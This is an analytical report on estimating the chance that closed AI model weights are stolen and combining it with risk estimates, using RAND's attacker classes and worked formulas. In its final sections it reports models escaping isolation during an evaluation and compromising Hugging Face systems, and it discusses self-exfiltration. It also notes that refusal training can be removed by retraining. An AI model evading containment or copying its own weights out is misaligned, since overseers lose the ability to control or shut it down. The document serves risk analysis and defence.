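# Estimating the probability that AI model weights are stolen, and including it in AI risk estimates

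## Closed weights, open weights and the people who might steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. Several of the leading developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell remote access. This lets them filter requests, watch for abuse and block customers who misuse the service. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these controls. An estimate of how dangerous such a model is must therefore account for how likely someone is to steal it, which is a question about espionage and computer security as much as about AI.

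### What a thief gets

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into the next fragment of text. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps, over an enormous body of text, until the model's predictions are good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

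Running a finished model costs far less than training it. The weights are a very large file, and the arithmetic gives the same results on anyone's machines, with or without the developer's permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things a thief would need, computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts fit together, a small piece of information that many engineers know and that an attacker might work out from the weights. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*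 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the study's lead author, added that a thief would also need some understanding of machine learning, and called such needs "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

That judgement applies to some thieves more than others. The largest models run only on racks of specialised chips. A criminal group can rent these chips and a state can buy them, but a hobbyist might get little use from a stolen copy.

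In closed deployment, a developer offers its model only through servers that it controls. Users send inputs through a web page or a programming interface and get outputs back without direct access to the weights, according to NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and information policy. Some developers also let customers adapt a model by further training, without giving them the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Nobody can reverse such a release, because deleting the file from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

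A stolen closed model is *effectively open*, meaning that an outsider holds its weights and can run and modify them, whether or not the public ever sees them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. They expect the risks to resemble those of an open release, but possibly without any of the precautions. A developer who plans to publish a model knows that strangers will tamper with it and can prepare for that. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, for instance, OpenAI tested versions trained for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer who expects to keep the weights private has less reason to do this, and may rely on safeguards on its servers instead. Closed models are also more capable on average, so a thief tends to get a better model than the public can download.

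### Safeguards that stay on the server

Much of what makes a closed model safe to offer lies outside its weights. The clearest example is the classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5, the version for general release, runs behind broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 went only to invited users. Someone who stole the weights of either would have both models without their classifiers.

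A model also works when its filters are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

Monitoring depends on the server too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic could do this because the offenders' requests passed through its own machines, where it can inspect traffic and close accounts. A thief running a private copy sends the developer no traffic and has no account to close. When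 the developer learns of a new way around the safeguards, it can change the model for every customer or withdraw it, but neither step affects the stolen copy.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in the weights when they are stolen, so a stolen copy will at first refuse too. This gives little protection against a determined thief. Refusal is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, with no separate protection, so anyone who has the weights can remove it through further training while leaving most of the knowledge in place. This takes far less computing than the original training did, because the model only has to change how it uses what it already knows.

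The one better defence developers have here is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because it is harder to extract something from a model that never learned it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. They consider it uncertain how well all such measures work against real attackers.

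### What "as deployed" assumes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might support a claim that the risk of someone misusing its assistant, as deployed, is low. The developer has a red team, people with permission to attack the system, try to get round the safeguards, and uses their attempts to estimate how much effort this takes. It then feeds the estimate into a model of how far that effort would deter people with bad intentions, and keeps the resulting risk figure up to date while the service runs.

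The developer's estimate covers only people who use the assistant through the developer's service. Somebody with a private copy of the weights bypasses the filters and monitoring, and so avoids most of the effort that the red team measured. The phrase "as deployed" therefore implies that nobody else has the weights, and the developer's figure is the probability of misuse if that assumption holds. The figure may be a good estimate of that probability, but the risk from the model as such also depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and what would happen if it did.

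In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's argument that a capable model poses a tolerable risk of misuse relies partly on training the model to refuse harmful requests or suppressing its ability to answer them. Someone with the weights may get round many of these measures, so the argument also includes security against theft.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

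The likelihood of a theft depends heavily on who is attempting it. A single figure for all attackers would mean very little, because they range from students to foreign intelligence services. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research secrets.

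| Class | Team | Duration | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; better hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
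| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in more than one class. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. A model's risk of theft therefore depends greatly on whether such a state regards it as a routine target or a priority.

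The budgets cover a single operation, to which a state brings tools, infrastructure and legal powers built up over decades. RAND warns that the usual method of pricing an attack, as if it were developed from scratch, overstates what such an attacker has to spend. OC3 includes both outside gangs and employees who turn thief. Such an employee may have almost no money and little hacking skill, but starts with access that a gang would need months to gain. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a comparable investment, even though the defences only partly overlap.

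Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a goal and a benchmark. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND, with help from experts, estimated to be the minimum for reaching the goal. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
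| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Software interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
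| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it faces. In 2024 RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, which would have limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange for protection. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers currently commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security.

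It is tempting to read a probability off this scale, for example by supposing that a developer at SL3 is safe from criminals and will lose its weights to any state that wants them. The scale does not support that. It ranks defences by the attackers they should withstand, and the terms "likely" and "most" have no numbers attached. Nor do the definitions say how often anyone will attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's defences stop 95 out of every 100 operations of a given class. If one such operation a year comes its way, the chance of theft that year is 5%. With ten, each independent of the others, it is about 40%. The security level is the same in both cases. (RAND's separate ratings of how feasible each attack route is also refer to a single operation.)

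The ranking itself is also in doubt at the top levels, where the stakes are highest. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that has implemented every SL4 measure has therefore met a considered but disputed benchmark, and no one knows how often it would defeat an intelligence service.

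RAND presents the levels as a calibration aid for relating security measures to their expected results, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their own extension as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An organisation can use the extension to judge what protection it would probably need to keep out a given kind of attacker. To estimate the chance of theft in a particular year, it would also need to know how many attackers of each class will try and how often they succeed against defences of that strength. Those figures have to come from other sources, such as the record of past espionage, tests of real defences or expert judgement.

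## The formula that combines theft probability with two risk estimates

In any given year, either someone steals a closed model's weights or nobody does. A developer's risk estimate for the model as deployed covers only the years without a theft. The total risk, R, is an average over both possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

R = (1 − p) × R_C + p × R_O

The theft probability, p, is the probability that a specified kind of attacker takes a usable copy of the weights within a specified period. The closed-weights risk, R_C, is the probability of a specified harm in that period if no theft occurs. The stolen-weights risk, R_O, is the probability of the same harm in the same period if a theft occurs.

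### Derivation and a worked example

The formula is a case of the law of total probability, a basic theorem about splitting an event into separate cases. Harm can occur in a year with a theft or in a year without one. No year is both, so the two probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(no theft and harm) + P(theft and harm)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The chance of both a theft and harm is therefore p × R_O, and the chance of harm without a theft is (1 − p) × R_C. Adding these two chances gives the formula.

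Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_C is 0.1%, R_O is 2% and p is 10% a year. Out of 100,000 years, 90,000 pass without a theft, and harm occurs in 0.1% of them, or 90. In the other 10,000 years someone steals the weights, and harm occurs in 2% of those, or 200. That makes 290 harmful years in 100,000, a total risk of 0.29%. Years with a theft are a tenth of all years but account for 0.20 percentage points of the total risk, more than two thirds.

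The formula can also be written as R = R_C + p × (R_O − R_C), which adds a correction to the developer's figure. Here the correction is 0.19 percentage points rather than 0.20, because 10 of the 200 harmful years with a theft would have been harmful even without the theft.

### What has to match

The definition of theft must put every possible year in exactly one of the two branches. A year in which someone copies the weights and the developer never notices belongs in the stolen branch, even though the developer would report it as a year without theft.

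R_O has to include harm through the developer's own service, because the service normally keeps running after a theft. Some analysts will find it easier to estimate the harm from the stolen copy alone, which in the example would be about 1.9% if the two sources of harm are independent. The total is then R_C + p × 1.9%, which again comes to 0.29%. Adding p × R_O to the full R_C would count harm through the service twice in years with a theft.

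All three quantities must also refer to the same model, harm and period. This rule is easy to break by accident because the estimates usually come from different people. A security team may estimate the chance of theft per year, while a biosecurity expert considers everything a stolen model might lead to over its lifetime. An estimate of R_O may come from experience with published models, which tend to be weaker than the closed model in question. Definitions of harm can also differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares a year's expected cyber damage, summed over many attacks, with a $1 billion threshold in Californian law that applies to a single incident, and it acknowledges the mismatch. If one branch of the formula used the annual sum and the other used the single incident, the result would have no clear meaning.

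The baseline risk, the probability of the same harm if the model did not exist, can be included in both risk estimates or subtracted from both. If R_C measures only the risk the model adds while R_O includes attacks that would have happened anyway, theft will look worse than it is. The formula also works with expected deaths or expected damage, which many published risk models use, instead of the probability of a single event.

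### When the theft happens

If 2% is the risk from a full year with a stolen copy in circulation, the worked example assumes that every theft happens on 1 January. If theft is equally likely at any time, a stolen copy is in circulation for an average of six months of the year in which it is taken. With a 10% chance of theft, that is about 5% of the total time. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%. Keeping p at 10% and lowering R_O to 1.05%, the average of half a year at each level of risk, gives the same answer. An analyst should make only one of these corrections.

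A thief may also need time to do any harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar case in which all the safeguards on an AI assistant suddenly collapsed. With their example settings, the annual risk took three months to rise above the developer's threshold, because the people misusing the assistant needed time to carry out their plans. There, the developer could use those months to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Neither step would affect a stolen copy, but the delay still lowers the risk within the first year. If a stolen copy did no harm for the first three months, the average exposure after a theft would fall from six months to about three and a half, and the total risk would fall to about 0.15%.

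Over longer periods the effect of timing reverses. A theft in December adds almost nothing to that year's risk, but it can add to the risk in every later year, since nobody can recall the copy. To follow this over several years, it helps to describe theft by a hazard rate, the rate at which theft is expected per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through each short interval without a theft is always the same. Multiplying these chances together gives

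p = 1 − exp(−hazard × time)

A 10% chance of theft in one year corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 a year. At that rate, the probability of theft over five years is 41% rather than 50%, because a first theft can happen only once. The table shows the example over those five years, assuming a stolen copy stays equally dangerous throughout.

| Year | Chance of a theft by the end of the year | Average share of the year under stolen conditions | Risk of harm in that year |
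|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 27% | 23% | 0.54% |
| 4 | 34% | 31% | 0.69% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% | 0.82% |

The five-year risk comes to about 2.6%. Multiplying the first year's 0.195% by five would give less than 1%.

The assumption that a stolen copy stays equally dangerous is probably too pessimistic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the stolen copy adds little to what attackers already have. If a theft adds risk for only one year, it contributes about 0.7 percentage points to the five-year total in the example, compared with 2.1 points if the extra risk never fades. Anyone making a multi-year estimate should therefore state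 how quickly they expect the stolen model to go out of date.

Hazard rates can also be used to compare figures for different periods. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, quantifies RAND's security levels. A developer meets a level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching attacker class to steal the weights in under two months. If a developer only just meets this standard and faces six independent attempts in a row over a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%, which is a hazard of about 0.31 a year.

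The attempts may well not be independent. The 5% could instead be the chance that the developer has overlooked a weakness that any competent attacker would find. In that case, either the first attempt succeeds or they all fail, so the chance of theft over the year stays at 5%. The same two-month figure is therefore compatible with an annual probability anywhere from 5% to 26%, depending on whether the uncertainty is about luck in each attack or about the defences themselves.

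The hazard can also change over time, as developers improve their security and attackers get better tools. In that case, we multiply the hazard for each period by the period's length and add the results before applying the formula. For example, six months at 0.1 a year followed by six months at 0.3 a year gives a sum of 0.2, and so a probability of about 18%.

### Several possible thieves

A single R_O doesn't account for differences in what thieves could do with a model and what they would want to do. What they could do depends partly on money. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if leading models come to need much more computing for each use, running a stolen one on a large scale could cost the thief far more than training it cost the developer. A state could afford that more easily than a criminal group.

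The formula can accommodate this by replacing p × R_O with a sum over attacker classes:

R = (1 − p) × R_C + Σ (p_k × R_k)

For each class k, p_k is the chance that it steals the weights and R_k is the risk of harm if it does. The total theft probability p is the sum of the p_k. The next table splits the earlier example among three of RAND's classes, again with invented numbers.

| Thief | Chance of theft (p_k) | Risk after the theft (R_k) | Contribution |
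|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate or insider (OC3) | 3% | 4% | 0.12% |
| State, standard operation (OC4) | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| State, top-priority operation (OC5) | 2% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Together | 10% | 2% on average | 0.20% |

The total is the same as before, but a developer can use the table to compare security measures. If it stopped every theft by criminals and insiders, the theft probability would fall from 10% to 7%, and the contribution from theft would fall from 0.20% to 0.08%. If it stopped the standard state operations instead, the theft probability would fall further, to 5%, but the contribution from theft would fall only to 0.15%. A developer that tried only to minimise p would choose the second option and end up with more risk. With other values of R_k the ranking could be reversed, so the better option depends on what each kind of thief would do with the model.

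The sum is correct only if no theft appears in two rows. The simplest rule is to assign each case to whoever steals the weights first, and to include in R_k the chance that others get them later. Without such a rule, the separate probabilities can add up to more than the true total. If 3%, 5% and 2% were independent chances of theft by each class, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.7%, slightly less than their sum of 10%. That error is negligible, but chances of 40%, 50% and 30% would add up to an impossible 120%, while the true figure would be 79%. Hazard rates avoid the problem because the hazards of independent thieves can be added.

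Real thieves may not succeed or fail independently, since a single flaw in the developer's systems could let several of them in. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* when an attacker has several routes to the same goal. Where two routes share a step, they calculate the probability of that step once instead of treating the routes as independent. A model of weight theft could treat a flaw that all attackers might exploit in the same way.

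The classes also overlap after the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The risk from a careful state thief therefore includes the risk from everyone who might eventually receive its copy, including people who could never have broken into the developer's servers. Suppose the risk is 1% if the state keeps the model secret and 8% if the model becomes public, and that the chance of its becoming public is one in ten. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. Almost half of this comes from the possibility that the model becomes public.

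### When the more dangerous model is also the likelier target

So far we have treated p and R_O as known numbers, but in practice both are uncertain. If they tend to be high together, averaging the plausible values of each and multiplying the two averages gives the wrong answer.

Both p and R_O are likely to rise with a model's capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that cyber-capable institutions become more interested in stealing AI systems as the systems become more capable. A thief can also do more damage with a more capable model. An analyst who is unsure how capable the next model will be is therefore unsure about both p and R_O.

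Suppose a model is equally likely to be modest, with a p of 2% and an R_O of 0.5%, or very capable, with a p of 20% and an R_O of 4%. The stolen term, p × R_O, is 0.01% in the first case and 0.8% in the second, for an average of 0.405%. Multiplying the average p of 11% by the average R_O of 2.25% gives only 0.2475%, which understates the term by almost two fifths. The difference of 0.1575 percentage points is the covariance of p and R_O, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

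The original formula is still correct here, provided that R_O is the risk *given* a theft. A theft is evidence about which kind of model the developer has. Ten of every eleven thefts in this example involve the very capable model, so the risk given a theft is about 3.7%, well above the plain average of 2.25%. Because thieves choose what they steal and when, R_O can also differ from the risk that would follow if the developer published its weights on a randomly chosen day.

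The more capable model could instead be harder to steal, if developers protect their most dangerous models well enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises stronger protection for its weights if its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. Swapping the two theft probabilities in the example, so that the modest model has a p of 20% and the capable one a p of 2%, lowers the average stolen term to 0.09%.

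The same four input numbers can give anything from 0.09% to 0.405%, depending on how the inputs are related. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) develops a general method for such cases. It keeps what is known about each input fixed and searches for the lowest and highest results that any pattern of dependence between the inputs could produce. In Iskandar's illustrative model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave too narrow a range of plausible outcomes. For weight theft, it may be right to report a wide range when nobody knows whether security will keep pace with capability.

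When estimates come from experts, part of the problem is easy to fix. An expert who thinks AI models are very dangerous may also think that thieves will try harder to get them. Murray and colleagues preserve such connections by drawing all the inputs for each run of their simulation from a single expert. For theft, one could similarly multiply each expert's p by that expert's R_O and then average the products. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method still omits one such connection, between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although they expect easier attacks to attract more attackers.

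### How published risk models treat theft

No published safety case or risk model seems to give theft its own probability and a separate estimate of the risk that follows, although the literature is scattered and may contain an example. The usual approach is to assume that the weights are secure.

The structure of the safety case by Clymer and colleagues almost matches the formula. One of its claims is that risk stays below a threshold *if* the safeguards remain in place, which corresponds to R_C. Another is that the safeguards will remain in place, which amounts to setting p close to zero. The hypothetical developer supports this second claim by citing its own procedures and a judgement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". The safety case is about novices with less than $30,000, who probably could not steal the weights themselves but could download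 a copy that a better-equipped thief had released.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* is more explicit about the danger. Its argument assumes that a developer's controls are always in use, and it names theft as a major reason this assumption might fail. It recommends security that matches the interest of potential attackers. Security is again a condition for the argument to hold, not a term in a sum. Developers' own commitments give an analyst little basis for estimating the probability of theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one commitment, to make theft "extremely difficult", and gives it a score of zero for quantitative security thresholds.

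Anterola and colleagues come closest to the formula. They estimate how much extra cyber damage a model would cause under different conditions of release, taking public access through a programming interface as the standard. Each condition has an exposure factor:

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

The first four terms describe who can use the model, how much of its ability they get, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection. Anterola and colleagues add leakage separately, much as the formula adds p × R_O, but they do not divide it into a chance of theft and a consequence. For a model that a company uses only internally, they attribute the remaining exposure to insider misuse, compromise or theft, and set that exposure at roughly zero.

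Their damage estimates depend heavily on that zero. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they estimate extra damage of $135.8 billion a year with open weights, $67.9 billion with public access, $0.32 billion with access for vetted customers only, and less than $0.01 billion with internal use only. They say the exposure factors behind these figures are their own uncited assumptions. If a stolen copy did as much damage as published weights, the figure for internal use would imply a theft probability below about 1 in 13,600 a year.

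The formula gives a similar result for vetted access. The expected damage without theft is $0.32 billion, below the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. A 1% chance of theft at the start of the year would raise it to 0.99 × $0.32 billion + 0.01 × $135.8 billion, or about $1.7 billion. A 0.5% chance would raise it to about $1 billion. These calculations assume that the stolen copy becomes available to everyone, as published weights are. If the thief kept it private and the damage were a tenth as large, the theft probability would have to be about 5% for the expected damage to reach $1 billion.

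## Which events count as theft

A workable definition of the theft probability, p, is the probability that, within a stated period, an attacker outside the developer's control obtains a usable copy of a named model's weights without the developer's permission. The theft counts even if nobody notices it.

Journalists and officials use "theft" more loosely, for unauthorised logins, imitation and leaked research. Some of these events are serious, but they don't cause the harm that R_O measures, which comes from someone running the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. An analyst who counts them in p will therefore overestimate the risk, because p is multiplied by that harm.

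The definition refers to a specific model because a developer usually has several, and the older ones may be much less dangerous. If a developer has five models, each with an independent 3% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one is 14%. An R_O estimated for the best model applies only to that model's 3%, not to the 14%. Two products with the same weights, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one model.

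The period should begin when the weights first exist, which can be months before release. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training and keep some models for internal use only, and a thief can take any of these.

### Whose control the weights are under

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the full model appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Someone who already had access posted the files, so nobody had to break into Meta. In their letter to the company, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) put "leak" in quotation marks.

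Whether the public posting of Meta's model weights was a theft depends on what "control" means. If a licence agreement is enough, the researchers' copies were under Meta's control until someone posted one publicly, and the posting was a theft. If control means being able to filter, monitor and cut off use, Meta gave it up voluntarily when the first researcher downloaded the weights, so the posting was not a theft.

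The second meaning fits the formula better. R_C is the risk from a model behind its developer's safeguards, and the researchers' copies of LLaMA were never behind any. On this reading, LLaMA was a limited release that became a general one. Bengio and colleagues seem to have classified it similarly, since almost three years later they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. The choice affects counts of past thefts, because there are so few cases that one can decide whether the count is zero.

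Control in this sense can extend beyond the developer's own buildings. If a cloud company hosts the weights but all requests still pass through the developer's filters, the model remains closed, and someone who copies it from the cloud company commits theft. An employee who has permission to work with the weights in the office commits theft when they take a copy home, even if no hacking is involved.

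### Using or imitating a model without its weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, because of the model's hacking abilities, offered it only to selected organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was located using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. More than two weeks after the announcement, the group reportedly still had access.

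These people could use the model, but nothing in the reports suggests that they had its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. This was an early finding, so it is weaker evidence than the result of a completed investigation would be. If the finding is right, the group's requests went to a service that Anthropic could shut off.

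The group's reported behaviour fits this. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that its members asked for simple things such as websites to avoid Anthropic's attention. Someone with a private copy of the weights would have had no reason to be so careful.

The incident therefore belongs in R_C, which has to cover harm caused by intruders as well as by approved customers. For example, when Anterola and colleagues estimate the damage from a model that only vetted customers can use, their figure is too low if it assumes that vetting always works.

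Distillation is another way to get something valuable out of a closed model. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on a large scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

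Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), calls Chinese companies' distillation of US models stealing, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also writes of stolen capabilities. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate and useful in research. They object to how the Chinese companies used it and for what purpose.

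Whatever its legal status, distillation produces a different model, not a copy of the weights. The new model may perform nearly as well as the original on the kinds of questions its makers asked the original, and much worse on others. If the original's classifiers block dangerous answers, the new model has fewer of them to learn from, but it can still pick up general skills that help with dangerous work.

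Counting distillation as theft would greatly overstate the total risk. If the agencies are right, p for the four American developers would be close to 100%. In the earlier example, with an R_C of 0.1% and an R_O of 2%, the total risk would rise from 0.29% to about 2%. But that 2% is the risk from a full copy of the model, which the imitators don't have. Imitations can cause harm whether or not the weights are stolen, so if the analyst wants to include that harm, it belongs in both R_C and R_O.

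A spy might also take a developer's research methods but not the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A rival could use them to build a strong model sooner or more cheaply, but would still need to find the computing power and train the model. The new model would have its own weights, and perhaps its own safeguards.

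The theft of methods is also much harder to define as a yes-or-no event. Weights are a file, and comparing two files can show whether one is a copy of the other. Methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so two investigators with all the facts might disagree about whether enough had leaked to count as theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of this information. They identify 44 ways of attacking such secrets and give them a separate scale of five security levels. The theft of methods likewise needs its own probability and its own estimate of the resulting harm.

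### When a copy is usable

A thief who copies an encrypted weights file without the key cannot run the model. If the thief obtains the key a year later, the theft should be dated to the day they obtained it. Likewise, if a thief has the weights but still has to work out the architecture, the theft should be dated to the day they do so.

Partial copies are harder to judge, because the amount of data missing is a poor guide to the amount of ability missing. Engineers often shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to four reduces a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, and a thief who takes the smaller file often gets a model that is only modestly less capable. But if a thief takes three quarters of the original file and every fourth layer is missing, the model may produce nonsense until further training repairs some of the damage.

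It is better to judge a copy by what it can do. An analyst could call a copy usable if someone with enough computing power could bring it to 90% of the original's score on tests relevant to the stated harm, for less than 1% of the original training cost. Both numbers are arbitrary, and a developer worried about a particular weapon might choose stricter ones. But the analyst has to set them before asking anyone for a probability, because otherwise people may estimate the probability of different events.

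The phrase "someone with enough computing power" includes thefts by people who cannot run the model themselves. A hobbyist who steals a very large model, for example, may be unable to run it but could publish it or sell it to somebody who can. It is simplest to count this as a theft and account for the hobbyist's lack of chips when estimating the risk that follows. Lowering both p and the later risk for this reason would count the lack of chips twice.

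A recent breach shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply the test. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which provides systems for running and training AI models, announced that intruders had gained access to some customers' model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes these weights as incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) calls them unfinished.

The two words could mean an incomplete file, which may be useless, or an unfinished model, saved partway through training, which can be a complete file that runs well and is only somewhat less capable than the final version. Access also doesn't prove that the intruders copied anything, since someone can open a storage system without downloading a very large file from it. The breach might therefore be a weight theft or a near miss, and someone compiling a record of thefts would do better to estimate the probability that it was a theft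 than to force it into either category.

### A model that copies itself out

A sufficiently capable AI system might copy its own weights to machines outside the developer's control. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company responded in part by quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible.

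A model can act on another company's computers while its weights stay on the developer's own. Harm from such actions belongs in R_C, because the developer can still switch the model off. Once a complete copy runs somewhere the developer cannot reach, the developer cannot switch that copy off, much as after a theft. However, there may be no thief in this case, and RAND's attacker classes describe people with budgets and deadlines, so they do not cover a model acting on its own.

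We could stretch the definition of theft to include this case, but it seems better to give it a separate term:

R = (1 − p − s) × R_C + p × R_O + s × R_S

Here s is the chance that the model copies itself out before anyone steals it, and R_S is the risk of the stated harm if it does. p now covers only the cases in which a human steals the model first. If s is 0.5% and R_S is 10%, both invented for illustration, the total in the earlier example rises from 0.29% to about 0.34%.

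Keeping p and s separate is useful because they depend on different things. Limits on how fast data can leave a building help against both a spy and a model trying to send out its own weights, but vetting employees helps only against the spy. The value of s also depends on how the developer trained the model and whether the model would try to leave at all. If an outsider tricks or instructs a model into sending out its weights, that counts as theft and belongs in p.

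### From a theft to an announcement

Unnoticed thefts count towards p, but the public can only learn of a theft if someone detects and discloses it. People can therefore easily confuse the probability of a theft with the probability of hearing about one, or of hearing who did it.

Suppose the probability of a theft this year is 20%. If a theft happens, the developer has a 50% chance of detecting it, and a 50% chance of disclosing a theft it has detected. Suppose also that someone publicly names the culprit in 40% of disclosed cases.

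| Event this year | Chance, given the event above | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | – | 20% |
| The developer detects the theft | 50% | 10% |
| The developer discloses it | 50% | 5% |
| Someone publicly names the culprit | 40% | 2% |

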